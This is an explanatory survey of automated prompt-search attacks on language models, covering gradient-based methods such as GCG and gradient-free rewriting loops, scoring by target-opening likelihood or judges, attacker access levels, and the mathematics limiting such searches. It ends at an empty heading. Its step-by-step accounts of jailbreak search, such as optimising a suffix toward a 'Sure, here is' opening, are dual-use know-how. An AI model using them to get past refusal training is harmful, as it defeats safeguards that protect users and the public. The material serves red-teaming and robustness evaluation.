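# Gradient-Free Search over Prompts for Attacking Language Models

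## Attacking a language model by searching over prompts

A prompt is the text given to a language model. Some prompts make a model get an easy question wrong or write something its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers find many of these prompts by automated search. A program tries candidate prompts, scores the model's replies, and makes new candidates by varying the ones that scored well. Gradient-free (or zeroth-order) search uses only those scores. Gradient-based (or first-order) search also uses the derivative of a score with respect to the input, and computing that derivative requires the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

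### Basic terms

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. A model's vocabulary is its fixed list of tokens, usually tens of thousands or more. The model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that it computes with. Embeddings are points in a continuous space, but few of those points correspond to tokens. For example, no text gives the model the point halfway between the embeddings of "cat" and "dog".

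Developers use refusal training to teach models to decline harmful requests. In its most basic form, they train the model further on unsafe prompts paired with refusals (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024, *Against The Achilles' Heel*). In one experiment cited in that survey, adding such examples to the training data at a rate of just 3% made a Llama model notably safer.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around these restrictions. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classes it as an attack by the system's own user, who needs only the ability to send prompts. Other attacks only cause mistakes, and much of the research on search targets mistakes because they are harmless to study. Red teaming is the organised use of such attacks to find a system's flaws.

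### The search as an optimisation problem

Call the model under attack the target model, M. Let X be the set of prompts the attacker may use, and let s be a score for the reply. The attacker's problem is then:

```
maximise   S(x) = E[ s(x, y) ]    over prompts x in X
where      y is a reply that M gives to x
using      at most N queries
```

A query is one prompt sent to the target model and the reply received. The E is an average over replies, since most models pick their words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently. X is discrete, so a search can't move smoothly from one prompt to the next. It is also enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 strings of twenty tokens, so any real search tries only a tiny fraction of them.

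Attackers differ in what they search over. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), a software toolbox for this kind of search, looks for a short "trigger" that goes at a set place inside a longer prompt. It adds up the loss (a score to minimise) over many prompts, so the trigger it finds can work on a whole list of requests. Other attackers search over ordinary-language rewrites of the whole prompt.

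How much a successful attack reveals about a model depends on the choice of X. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) searches for rewrites that make a model answer multiple-choice questions wrongly. One of its examples is the question "What is p in 24 = 2p?" An unconstrained search could change the equation to 24 = 3p or order the model to answer falsely, but neither would expose a weakness. *SECA* therefore allows a rewrite only if it and the original imply each other, it adds and omits nothing of substance, and it has the same correct answer. A second language model checks these conditions, which "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" meets.

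### Two ways to score a reply

The likelihood score is the probability that the target model produces a string chosen in advance, usually the opening of a reply. For a string of T tokens, this is the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. Searches usually maximise its logarithm. In jailbreak research the string tends to be a compliant opening such as "Sure". Liang and colleagues needed only one token, the letter of the most probable wrong option.

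The alternative is to use a judge, which is a classifier or language model that rates the whole reply. Its rating is closer to what the attacker cares about, but it is coarse. If a rewrite raises the probability of a wrong answer from 1% to 4%, the likelihood score improves, but a judge would almost certainly give both versions zero because the model still nearly always answers correctly.

The likelihood of a chosen opening is only a proxy for a harmful reply. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that searches aimed at a fixed opening tend to produce replies that recite it word for word, while a different objective produced replies in the model's usual style. The score also partly reflects how readily a model uses a given phrase, which varies between models. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) tested this with a harmless request for a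 blog post about a software library. The probability of beginning with "Sure, here's a blog post" varied widely between models and was extremely low for several that had undergone extra safety training, although there was nothing to refuse.

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) optimizes a judge's rating of the model's actual replies instead of the likelihood of a fixed opening. Against one version of Llama 3 hardened against attacks, the new objective succeeded about half the time, while a standard attack aimed at the fixed opening almost never did. However, a search can exploit the judge's errors.

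The effect of the score is hard to isolate. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) describes a search for rewordings of a question that make a model misreport a passage it has just received. The search had two versions, one maximising the likelihood of "Unable to answer" and the other maximising a judge's score. The model abstained or hedged in 56% of the successful attacks in the likelihood version, against 23% in the judge version. Most of this gap probably comes from the models rather than the target string, because the likelihood version was run on small open models and the judge version on commercial ones. A different attack, which relied on the judge in both settings, also showed a fall, from 44% on the open models to 23% on the commercial ones.

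Whatever score guides the search, researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of test requests for which the judge counts at least one prompt within the allowed budget as a success. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK*, a review of 272 studies, that this rate describes the whole configuration of target, access, attack settings, test requests and judge, and should not be treated as a property of the attack. The rate also needs a baseline, such as the result of repeatedly trying the original wording. Liang and colleagues kept only questions for which every target model's top choice was the right answer. Even so, in thirty tries at the original wording, Llama-3-3B gave at least one wrong answer with a false explanation on 48% of the questions. Their rewrites raised that to 80%. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the rewrites raised the rate from 10% to 37%.

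### What the attacker can see

The attacker's access to the target model limits both the scores and the methods available.

| Access | Usual name | Available scores | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | White-box | Likelihood or judge | Gradient-based search, plus every method below |
| Output probabilities | Gray-box | Likelihood or judge | Random edits, genetic algorithms or rewriting, with likelihood as a guide |
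| Text only | Black-box | Judge | The same gradient-free methods, with only the judge as a guide |

The names for these levels are not quite settled. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls the middle level "black-box (with logits)", where logits are the raw numbers from which a model computes its probabilities. NIST uses "gray-box" for any partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights.

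A company that offers its model over the internet can choose which of the lower two rows applies. NIST lists withholding probabilities and capping the number of queries among the measures that make attacks harder. Neither measure stops every attack, because an attacker can run the search on a different model whose weights are public, and the resulting prompts sometimes work on the closed model.

More access to a model does not guarantee a better attack. Sharma and colleagues attacked Llama 3.1 8B using passages that deliberately contradict common knowledge. Gradient-guided word changes turned 24% of faithful answers unfaithful, while rewrites guided only by output probabilities turned 61%. However, they restricted the gradient method to substitutions that kept the sentence's meaning close to the original, so this is weak evidence about gradients in general.

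### The loop

Nasr and colleagues observe that most attacks which adapt to their target share one four-step structure, whether the candidates come from a gradient, a genetic algorithm, a language model or a person at a keyboard. In the gradient-free case it looks like this:

```
pool = [original prompt]
repeat until a candidate succeeds or N queries are spent:
    PROPOSE  new candidates based on the pool
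    SCORE    the target model's reply to each one
    SELECT   the best allowed candidates, old or new
    UPDATE   the pool, and the proposer if it can learn
return the best candidate
```

The proposer is whatever generates the candidates. It might be a rule that swaps random tokens, or a language model with instructions to rephrase.

Here are two rounds of the search, worked by hand. The attacker wants the model to answer "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Sydney" instead of the correct answer, Canberra. The attacker can see output probabilities and scores each prompt by the probability that the reply begins with "Sydney". The original wording scores 0.02 (all the numbers here are invented). Each round has three proposals, and the pool holds one prompt.

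| Round | Candidate | Score | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which city is the capital of Australia? | 0.02 | Yes |
| 1 | Australia has its capital in which city? | 0.05 | Yes |
| 1 | Which famous harbour city is the capital of Australia? | 0.40 | No, it adds a false hint |
| 2 | Australia's capital is which city? | 0.04 | Yes |
| 2 | Of all the cities in Australia, which one is the national capital? | 0.09 | Yes |
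| 2 | New South Wales has its capital in which city? | 0.98 | No, Sydney is now correct |

In round 1 the search discards the harbour question despite its high score and keeps the version that scored 0.05. In round 2 the proposer works from that version, and the round ends with a prompt that scores 0.09. The search has now used seven queries, counting the original prompt. The model would still usually output "Canberra", so the search continues.

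With text-only access, the attacker would have learned very little from the same seven queries. The model would most likely have answered "Canberra" to all five fair versions, and a judge would have scored each one zero. The only apparent success, on the New South Wales question, would have been a false positive.

Liang and colleagues' algorithm is this loop with a larger pool. It scores the proposals first and sends only those that beat the current best to the equivalence checker, because the checker is the more expensive model. An attacker with few queries would instead check equivalence first and score only the proposals that pass. A candidate stays in the pool until a better one replaces it, so the best score never falls. For most of their target models, it levelled off within 30 iterations. The proposer is a weak point because a language model asked for several rewrites may return near-copies.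 Liang and colleagues call this semantic collapse and try to prevent it by randomly varying the proposer's instructions.

Methods differ most in their update step. In Liang and colleagues' version, only the pool changes. Other searches show the proposer its earlier attempts and their scores, and Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack also updates the proposer's weights as the scores come in.

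### A short history

The methods began with attacks on text classifiers. HotFlip (2018) used gradients to pick the character or word whose replacement would do most damage, while TextFooler and BERT-Attack replaced the words that mattered most to the classifier with synonyms or other words that fitted the context. In 2023 the attack GCG applied token gradients to chat models, optimising a string of tokens at the end of a request until the model complied. Its standard settings, as Nasr and colleagues describe them, use 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to produce a twenty-token suffix. PAIR, also from 2023, uses one language model to rewrite the whole prompt in response to a judge's feedback, and the title of its paper gives the number of queries as twenty. Attacks based on genetic algorithms and random search, which also need no gradients, developed over the same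 period.

### Why developers attack their own models

Developers run these searches to find failures before someone else does, and they can use those failures in training. Lin and colleagues describe a scheme in which one model generates unsafe requests while a second learns to refuse them. Search also tests defences better than a fixed list of old attack prompts does. A defence can do well on such a list simply because its designers worked from similar examples, and Nasr and colleagues found that defences with excellent results on fixed tests often failed once the attacker adapted.

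The same tools measure ordinary reliability. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini answered 72 of 100 questions faithfully when the passage contradicted common knowledge, but a text-only search over rewordings made it fail on about 70% of those 72. Such results are an upper bound on the model's worst-case faithfulness, because a stronger search could only lower the figure. Sharma and colleagues less accurately call them a lower bound on faithfulness. A search that finds nothing is poor evidence of safety for the same reason, and NIST warns that evaluations may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck could find.

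## Mathematical reasons why gradients guide word changes poorly

The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the input changes. Attacks that use it work very well against image classifiers, where the attacker can change every pixel slightly, recompute the gradient and repeat. Text doesn't allow slight changes, because swapping one token for another moves the input to a different embedding, often far away. The gradient describes the loss only near the starting point.

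### The linear estimate of a token swap

Suppose the token at some position has the embedding e_old, and the attacker is considering a replacement with the embedding e_new. Let ∇L be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position, computed at e_old. A first-order Taylor expansion treats the loss as if it changed at a constant rate in every direction:

```
L(e_new) ≈ L(e_old) + (e_new − e_old) · ∇L

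estimated change in loss = (e_new − e_old) · ∇L
```

The dot product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. If the sum is negative, the swap is predicted to lower the loss.

The estimate is attractive because it takes little compute. One forward pass (running the model on the prompt) and one backward pass (computing the gradient) give an estimate for every possible swap at every position. With twenty positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is two million swaps, and measuring them all exactly would take two million forward passes.

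The estimate assumes the gradient stays the same from e_old to e_new, but the real change in loss depends on the average gradient along the line between them. If Δ = e_new − e_old and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the loss curves, then the main error is ½ Δ·HΔ. Doubling Δ doubles the estimate but quadruples this error, so the largest predicted improvements are often the least reliable. The estimate also covers only one swap at a time, and two swaps that each lower the loss can raise it when combined.

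### A failure in one dimension

Imagine a model whose embeddings are single numbers. The loss is (e − 1)² and the current token sits at 0, so the current loss is 1. The derivative is 2(e − 1), which is −2 at the current token. There are two possible replacements:

| Replacement | Estimated change | Real change | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token at 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Token at 3 | −6 | +3 | 4 |

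The estimate ranks the token at 3 first, even though the token at 1 is the best possible choice. Both lie in the right direction, but the token at 3 overshoots and would quadruple the loss.

Ordinary gradient descent avoids this by taking short steps. A step to 0.2 would cut the loss to 0.64, and the attacker could then compute a new derivative and step again, but the attacker can't take that step because no token is located at 0.2.

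### From HotFlip to GCG

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the linear estimate to fool a classifier that sorted news stories into four topics. They wrote each character as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for the character present and a 0 for every other character in the alphabet. Changing "a" to "b" subtracts 1 from one entry and adds 1 to another, so the estimated change in loss is the difference between two partial derivatives. Here the attacker wants the loss to rise, because it measures the classifier's error. The attack runs as follows:

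1. Run the classifier forwards and backwards once.
2. Estimate the effect of every possible character change.
3. Keep the ten sequences of changes with the highest total estimates.
4. Repeat from each of the ten, changing at most 10% of the characters.

The attack doesn't use the real loss to choose changes. It still fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when a success required 90% confidence in the wrong topic. In one case, changing a single letter of "mood" made the classifier label a "World" story as "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. The classifier was so fragile that many changes worked, so an attacker didn't need to find the best one.

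Swapping whole words was harder. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review should change the classifier's answer, so it doesn't count as an attack. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed swaps only between words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and ruled out very common words such as "the". They found only 41 successful examples, or 2% of the reviews that the classifier had got right. The strict rules probably explain this low rate better than the gradient does.

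AutoPrompt (2020), a method for finding prompts that draw out a model's knowledge, added a check against the real loss. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) explains that HotFlip tries one candidate per iteration, whereas AutoPrompt tries several. AutoPrompt uses the gradient to shortlist tokens, runs the model on each, and keeps the best one.

GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, extended this in 2023 to all positions of a suffix at once. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, set out its steps:

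1. Start with a suffix of, say, twenty exclamation marks after the request.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which is the negative log-probability of a chosen opening such as "Sure, here is".
3. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the best gradient values.
4. Draw 512 single-token swaps at random from these shortlists.
5. Run the model on all 512 and measure the real loss of each.
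6. Adopt the swap with the lowest real loss, and return to step 2.

GCG thus uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps, then chooses among them by their actual loss. In the one-dimensional example, both tokens would make the shortlist. GCG would then measure losses of 0 and 4 and correctly choose the token at 1. A bad gradient estimate does lasting harm only if it keeps a good token off the shortlist, since shortlisting a bad token just wastes a forward pass.

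In the general search loop, the gradient belongs to the "propose" step, and everything after that is trial and error. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) takes advantage of this by replacing GCG's computed gradient with a predicted one and leaving the other steps unchanged. The prediction needn't be exact, because the search still chooses among candidates by their real loss.

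### How inaccurate the gradient is

In *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue that GCG has to test hundreds of swaps because the gradient doesn't predict their effects accurately. They then show that a deliberately altered gradient works better than the true one. Each block of a language model copies its input forward along a "skip connection" and adds the output of a small network. Li, Guo and colleagues halved the contribution of these networks to the gradient and otherwise ran GCG as usual. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this raised the share of suffixes that produced the target opening exactly from 54% to 72%. Weakening the skip connections' contribution instead reduced the share to zero.

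They attribute this to the two contributions pointing in partly opposite directions in most blocks. They also swapped random tokens, traced the effects through the model, and found that the skip connections carried most of the change in loss. The correct derivative, which describes tiny movements, was therefore a worse guide to the effect of replacing a whole token than a derivative they had deliberately made incorrect.

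*Faster-GCG* measures the error more directly by comparing the gradient's ranking of tokens with their ranking by real loss. The agreement score was 0.044, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Adding a penalty for distance between embeddings raised it to 0.285. With the paper's other changes in place, the penalty also raised the attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B from 59% to 66%. This fits the Taylor argument, since estimates are least reliable for distant tokens. However, the penalty is crude. In the one-dimensional example, a penalty of 3 per unit of distance would correctly rank the token at 1 above the token at 3, but would rank a nearly useless token at 0.1 above both.

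The figure of 0.044 is limited evidence because it comes from a one-token suffix and compares only the 64 tokens that the gradient had already shortlisted. A gradient could be good at separating promising tokens from hopeless ones even if it is poor at ordering the promising ones.

There is some evidence that the gradient is a noisy guide but better than chance. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) studied a harmless version of the problem, finding short prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of the model Gemma 2 2B. Among the swaps that GCG shortlisted, those that helped were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking, but the biggest improvements clustered near the top. Among tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, the better-ranked ones helped more often. Many useful tokens still ranked near the bottom, and most of these were punctuation and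 formatting.

Wu and colleagues looked for "glitch tokens", which a model fails to repeat when asked. They used the linear estimate to find tokens that made the model unusually uncertain, and searched only among the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token. Widening the neighbourhood generally reduced the number of glitch tokens found. They attribute this to the Taylor estimate getting worse with distance, which may be right, but earlier research had found that glitch tokens cluster in embedding space, so staying close to one would help even if the estimate were equally accurate at any distance.

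### Direction, step size and position

A swap can also score well by moving a long way in roughly the wrong direction. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) criticises GCG's ranking for mixing direction with step size. For example, suppose the loss falls fastest to the right, with a gradient of (−1, 0). Token A lies one unit to the right, at (1, 0), and has an estimated loss change of −1. Token B lies mostly off to the side, at (2, 3), but GCG ranks it higher because its estimated change is −2.

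*TAO-Attack* first keeps the tokens whose direction best matches the downhill direction, whatever their distance, then samples from them, favouring those that go furthest in that direction. This would keep A and probably discard B. It would not fix the one-dimensional failure, where both tokens lie in exactly the right direction and the further one overshoots.

Xu and colleagues report that the new ranking raised success rates and reduced the number of steps. Their full attack, *TAO-Attack*, which also changes the loss, succeeded on every test request against Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 54% for GCG. A later revision of *Faster-GCG*, a competing method, found a much smaller advantage when *TAO-Attack* and GCG used the same number of candidates and steps. *TAO-Attack* averaged 66.7% across five models and GCG averaged 65.8%, but GCG did better on Llama 3.1 8B.

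GCG also doesn't use the gradient to choose where to make a swap. The full estimate is e_new·∇L − e_old·∇L. The second term is the same for every replacement at a given position, so GCG can drop it when ranking tokens there. But the term differs between positions, and GCG picks positions at random. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) found that the winning swaps usually replaced a token for which e_old·∇L was positive, as the full formula would predict. Limiting the search to those positions and allowing several swaps at once made the attack up to 1.5 times as fast.

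### Optimising mixtures of tokens

Another approach is to make the problem continuous, solve it with ordinary gradient descent, and convert the answer back into text. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, do this with a method called GBDA. For each position, GBDA stores a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings:

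```
e(π) = π_1 e_1 + π_2 e_2 + ... + π_V e_V
```

Here π_j is the probability of token j, e_j is its embedding and V is the vocabulary size. The probabilities can change smoothly, so gradient descent works on them. GBDA adds random noise and a temperature setting, and at low temperatures almost all the weight falls on one token. At the end, it draws actual tokens from the probabilities.

However, a mixture can have a low loss even if all its tokens have higher losses. For example, if the loss is again (e − 1)² but the only tokens have embeddings 0 and 3, a mixture with two-thirds of its weight on the first and one-third on the second has an embedding of 1 and a loss of zero. The tokens have losses of 1 and 4, so a token drawn from this mixture has an average loss of 2, which is worse than keeping the token at 0. Converting the mixture to its nearest token is no better than keeping the token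 at 0, because it gives that same token.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of their sampled texts fail even when the optimisation succeeds, so they sample repeatedly until one works or they reach a limit. This method cut the accuracy of BERT, an older language model, from about 95% to 2.5% on a news-sorting task.

PEZ (2023) tries to prevent the mismatch during the search. According to *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026), PEZ keeps a continuous embedding but calculates each loss using the nearest token instead. It then uses the gradient at that token to update the continuous embedding.

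This solves the original example, with tokens at 0, 1 and 3. The continuous value starts at 0, where the gradient is −2. With a step size of 0.1, it moves to 0.2, then 0.4, then 0.6, where the nearest token is the one at 1. The loss and gradient at that token are both zero, so the search stops. But PEZ still gets no information about a new token until it reaches it, and Cakar and colleagues found that it did poorly at jailbreaks.

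Their own method, Soft-GCG, uses mixtures like GBDA's and gradually lowers the temperature, so that each mixture is nearly a single token by the end. On Llama-2-7B, it took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 minutes for GCG, and had a higher success rate. The success rate is weak evidence, because they counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. In another experiment in the same paper, GCG scored 76% by that measure but zero according to two classifiers that looked for harmful content.

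### Estimating a gradient without the weights

An attacker who can't compute a gradient may be able to estimate one from scores. The usual finite-difference formula changes one coordinate of an input z by a small amount δ in each direction:

```
∂L/∂z_i ≈ [ L(z + δu_i) − L(z − δu_i) ] / 2δ
```

The vector u_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. In the one-dimensional example, with z = 0 and δ = 0.1, the two losses are 0.81 and 1.21. Dividing their difference by 0.2 gives −2, the correct derivative.

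The formula requires the attacker to evaluate the loss at z + δ and z − δ in a continuous space, but a chat interface accepts only text. Converting each point to its nearest token doesn't solve this. With tokens at 0, 1 and 3, the points 0.1 and −0.1 both become the token at 0, so the estimated gradient is zero. Near the boundary between two tokens, the estimate depends mainly on the choice of δ. Even a perfect estimate would have all the weaknesses of the true gradient already described.

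One way around this is to vary probabilities instead of embeddings. *DiffZOO* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) attacks image generators by assigning a continuous weight to each possible synonym swap in a prompt. It samples swaps using these weights, queries the generator, and adjusts the weights using finite differences. Every query is real text, but the gradient estimates are noisy because a tiny change in a weight rarely changes which words are sampled.

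*Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (Maus, Wong and colleagues, 2023) searches the embedding space without estimating a gradient. The program proposes a set of embeddings, converts each to the nearest allowed token, sends the resulting text to the target model and scores the output. Each score belongs to a real prompt, so no final conversion to tokens can make the result worse. The embeddings can come from a different, smaller model, so the attacker doesn't need the target's weights.

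They tried two ways of choosing the next embeddings. The first, Square Attack, randomly changes about a tenth of the coordinates and keeps the best result. The second, a form of Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick promising points near the current best. It searches within a box that grows after a run of successes and shrinks after a run of failures.

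The targets were harmless. One prompt made an image generator draw dogs when asked for a mountain, and another made a chatbot give irrelevant answers to a programming question. The prompts were also very short, at four tokens for images and six for text. Even four tokens meant searching over 3,072 numbers. Estimating a gradient one coordinate at a time would have taken 6,144 queries, more than the 5,000 prompts allowed for an entire search on the easier image tasks.

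### Other obstacles

GCG needs a model's weights, so an attacker without access to those of a commercial model has to run it on an open model instead. The resulting suffixes often fail on the commercial model. In the revised *Faster-GCG*, suffixes optimised on a small open Qwen model had success rates of about 22% on Claude Sonnet 4, 6% on Gemini 3 Flash and under 1% on GPT-5-mini.

GCG edits a list of tokens, but a user sends text, which the model's software may split into different tokens. If a search places "un" next to "happy", the software may encode them as the single token "unhappy", and the model receives an input that the search never tested. Wu and colleagues remove tokens that change when converted to text and back. The problem also affects gradient-free edits of single tokens, but not searches that score the text as the target model receives it.

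GCG also needs a differentiable loss, usually one based on the probability that the reply starts with a fixed opening, which is a weak proxy for a successful attack. Xu and colleagues describe replies that begin as the attacker wanted and then refuse or continue with something harmless. In Li, Guo and colleagues' tests, 54% of GCG's suffixes produced the exact target opening, but a classifier judged only 38% of the attacks successful. A better gradient would not close that gap, because the search would still optimize for the opening instead of the success of the attack.

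Finally, gradient-guided search usually produces unreadable prompts. Cardoso and colleagues describe GCG's typical output as gibberish that mixes languages, scripts, punctuation and fragments of words. Such prompts are easier for a filter to catch, and they make it harder for a researcher to learn what caused the failure. An attacker can add a penalty for improbable text, but this restricts the search. When Cardoso and colleagues added one to GCG, heavier penalties led to weaker prompts, and human raters did not find the prompts produced with a moderate penalty noticeably easier to interpret.

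## Mathematical limits on search by proposals

A gradient-free search runs the target model on every prompt it scores, so it never relies on a bad estimate of the loss. But each run measures the loss for only one prompt, so the result depends heavily on which prompts the proposer is likely to generate.

### The number of possible prompts

Suppose the target model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and the attacker may use any string of twenty.

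```
all strings                 128,000^20         ≈ 1.4 × 10^102
one token changed           20 × 127,999       ≈ 2.6 million
two tokens changed          190 × 127,999^2    ≈ 3.1 × 10^12
```

GCG's 256,000 queries would cover only a tenth of the prompts that differ from a given prompt by one token. There are 190 ways to pick two positions out of twenty, and testing every two-token change at a thousand prompts a second would take about a century.

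A language model that proposes five rewrites of the whole prompt at each step gives the search five options instead of 2.6 million, and most of them will be sensible English. Over twenty steps there are still 5^20, or about 10^14, possible paths, though there may be far fewer distinct prompts because different paths can lead to the same wording. A search that keeps only the best rewrite at each step follows one of these paths and scores 100 prompts. The more serious problem is that the prompt the attacker needs may not be on any of the paths.

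### When greedy word choice works

A greedy search makes the best single change, keeps it, and then looks for the next one. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, asked when this comes close to the best combination of changes. Their attacker may replace up to m words in a document, choosing each replacement from a short list, to maximise a classifier's score for the wrong label. They proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

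Some cases are easier. Let f(S) be the highest score the attacker can reach by changing only the words in the set S. Mathematicians call f submodular if each change helps less when other changes are already in place:

```
f(X ∪ {i}) − f(X)  ≥  f(Y ∪ {i}) − f(Y)     whenever Y contains X, but not i
```

Allowing more changes never lowers f, because the attacker can always leave a word alone. For a function with both properties, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible improvement.

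Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two very simple classifiers. The first is a convolutional network that matches patterns against short windows of words and keeps the strongest match for each pattern. The proof for this network requires that the windows don't overlap, the final weights are never negative, and the permitted replacements never weaken a match. The second is a recurrent network that processes the words in order and whose memory is a single number.

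Nobody has shown that the property holds for modern language models, and there are good reasons to doubt it. In a language model, any word can alter the effect of any other. Imagine three possible word changes to a trivia question, with these invented results:

| Words changed | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| A alone, or B alone | 2% |
| C alone | 5% |
| C with either A or B | 5% |
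| A and B | 60% |

If the attacker may make two changes, greedy search picks C first and finishes at 5%, without finding that A and B work together.

The 63% guarantee also depends on the choice of score. Suppose each change adds 1 to the log-odds of the wrong answer. Three successive changes then raise its probability from 1% to 2.7%, then 6.9%, then 16.9%. The gains grow, so the probability isn't submodular, even though the changes don't interact in log-odds. Greedy search would still choose the right words here, but the guarantee would apply only to the log-odds. A yes-or-no judge is worse still, because it may return zero after each of the first two changes and a success only after the third.

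The guarantee also doesn't rule out methods that do better than greedy search. When Lei and colleagues let each method change 20% of the words in news articles, plain greedy search fooled a convolutional classifier on 28% of the articles. A method that used gradients to pick five words at a time, then tried their replacements in combination, fooled it on 45%. Lei and colleagues attribute part of the difference to dropout, a source of random noise in the classifier that can hide the effect of a single word.

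Rewriting whole prompts is even further from the theorem, since there is no fixed list of separate changes to combine.

### What selection can reach

The simplest search draws N independent candidates from a proposer and keeps the best. If each candidate succeeds with probability p, then:

```
P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N
```

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% after 20 tries, 63% after 100 and 95% after about 300. If each try has a one-in-a-million chance, reaching 95% takes about three million tries.

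Chen, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *When LLM Meets DRL*, use this formula to argue for guided search over random search. Their example is a grid of n² squares, one of which holds the target. Random guessing needs about 3n² tries for a 95% chance of finding it, whereas visiting the squares in order takes n² at most. But visiting them in order needs fewer tries because it never repeats a square, not because it is guided. Repeats hardly matter for an attacker drawing random strings from 10^102 possibilities, but they matter a great deal if a language model keeps proposing the same few rewrites.

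Selection can't make up for a proposer that almost never writes a good candidate. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derived the exact distribution of the best of N samples. They were studying ways to choose a model's best reply, but the mathematics is the same for prompts. Assuming no two candidates have the same score, the probability that candidate y wins is:

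```
P(y wins) = F(y)^N − G(y)^N

F(y) = probability that a random candidate scores no higher than y
G(y) = probability that a random candidate scores lower than y
```

For y to win, all N independently drawn candidates must score no higher than y, and at least one must be y itself. If F(y) is the probability that a single candidate scores no higher than y, and G(y) is the same probability with y itself excluded, then y wins with probability at most F(y)^N − G(y)^N. The difference between F(y) and G(y) is y's original probability. Since a^N − b^N is at most N(a − b) when 0 ≤ b ≤ a ≤ 1, selection multiplies the probability of any candidate by at most N.

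The same limit applies to a set of candidates. If each proposal has probability p of being in the set, the winner among N proposals is in the set with probability at most Np. For example, if one rewrite in 100,000 makes a model miss a particular trivia question, the best of 100 rewrites succeeds at most 0.1% of the time, however good the judge is.

Another way to measure the effect of selection is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the proposer. This takes the factor by which selection changed each candidate's probability and averages its logarithm over the winners. Beirami and colleagues proved that:

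```
KL(best of N ‖ proposer)  ≤  ln N − (N − 1)/N
```

The bound on divergence is 2.0 for N = 20 samples, 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. To always land in a set that the proposer hits once in a million tries, a search needs a divergence of at least ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. Each additional unit of divergence requires nearly three times as many samples.

This formula is not always an equality, though earlier papers had treated it as one. Beirami and colleagues give the counterexample of a proposer with only two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most double the probability of the better output, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The divergence is similarly bounded for a proposer with only a few distinct rewrites, and drawing more samples from it soon stops helping.

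### How repeated selection gets further

These bounds assume that the proposer stays the same. An iterated search breaks that assumption because, after each round, the proposer generates variations on the winner.

Suppose a trivia question needs four particular changes before the model gets it wrong, and each appears in a rewrite with probability 0.1, independently. All four appear together in one of every 10,000 rewrites on average. If the score instead rises with each correct change, and the search keeps one change before looking for the next, each takes about ten rewrites to find and the whole search takes about forty.

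Choosing the best of N candidates in each of T rounds can multiply the probability of a path by up to N^T, using NT queries. Five candidates in each of twenty rounds can raise the probability by a factor of about 10^14 with 100 queries. Using all 100 queries in a single round raises it by a factor of at most 100.

The larger factor is only an upper bound. If a judge scores every prompt zero until all four changes are in place, the scores don't distinguish candidates that are closer to success. The search then selects among them at random and loses most of the advantage.

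*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) treats an attack as a way of learning some hidden property. It claims that reducing the chance of error to ε takes at least log₂(1/ε)/I queries, where I is the information, in bits, that each reply carries about the property. This is false for a yes-or-no property. If the reply fully reveals the property, I is one bit and a single query is enough, but the formula requires ten queries for an error rate of one in a thousand. The mistake is in the proof's use of Fano's inequality, which never requires more than 1/I queries when yes and no are equally likely.

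Suppose exactly one of a million candidate prompts works. Finding it takes about 20 bits of information. A yes-or-no verdict on one candidate provides about 0.00002 bits, because the answer is almost certain to be no, so the search needs about a million queries. A score that always showed which half of the remaining candidates contained the right one would provide a full bit, and the search would need about twenty queries. Real scores fall somewhere between the two. In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments on seven models, the number of queries needed by attacks that adapted to the replies was roughly inversely proportional to the information the replies carried. Attacks that just kept paraphrasing did not follow this pattern.

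### The LIAR bound

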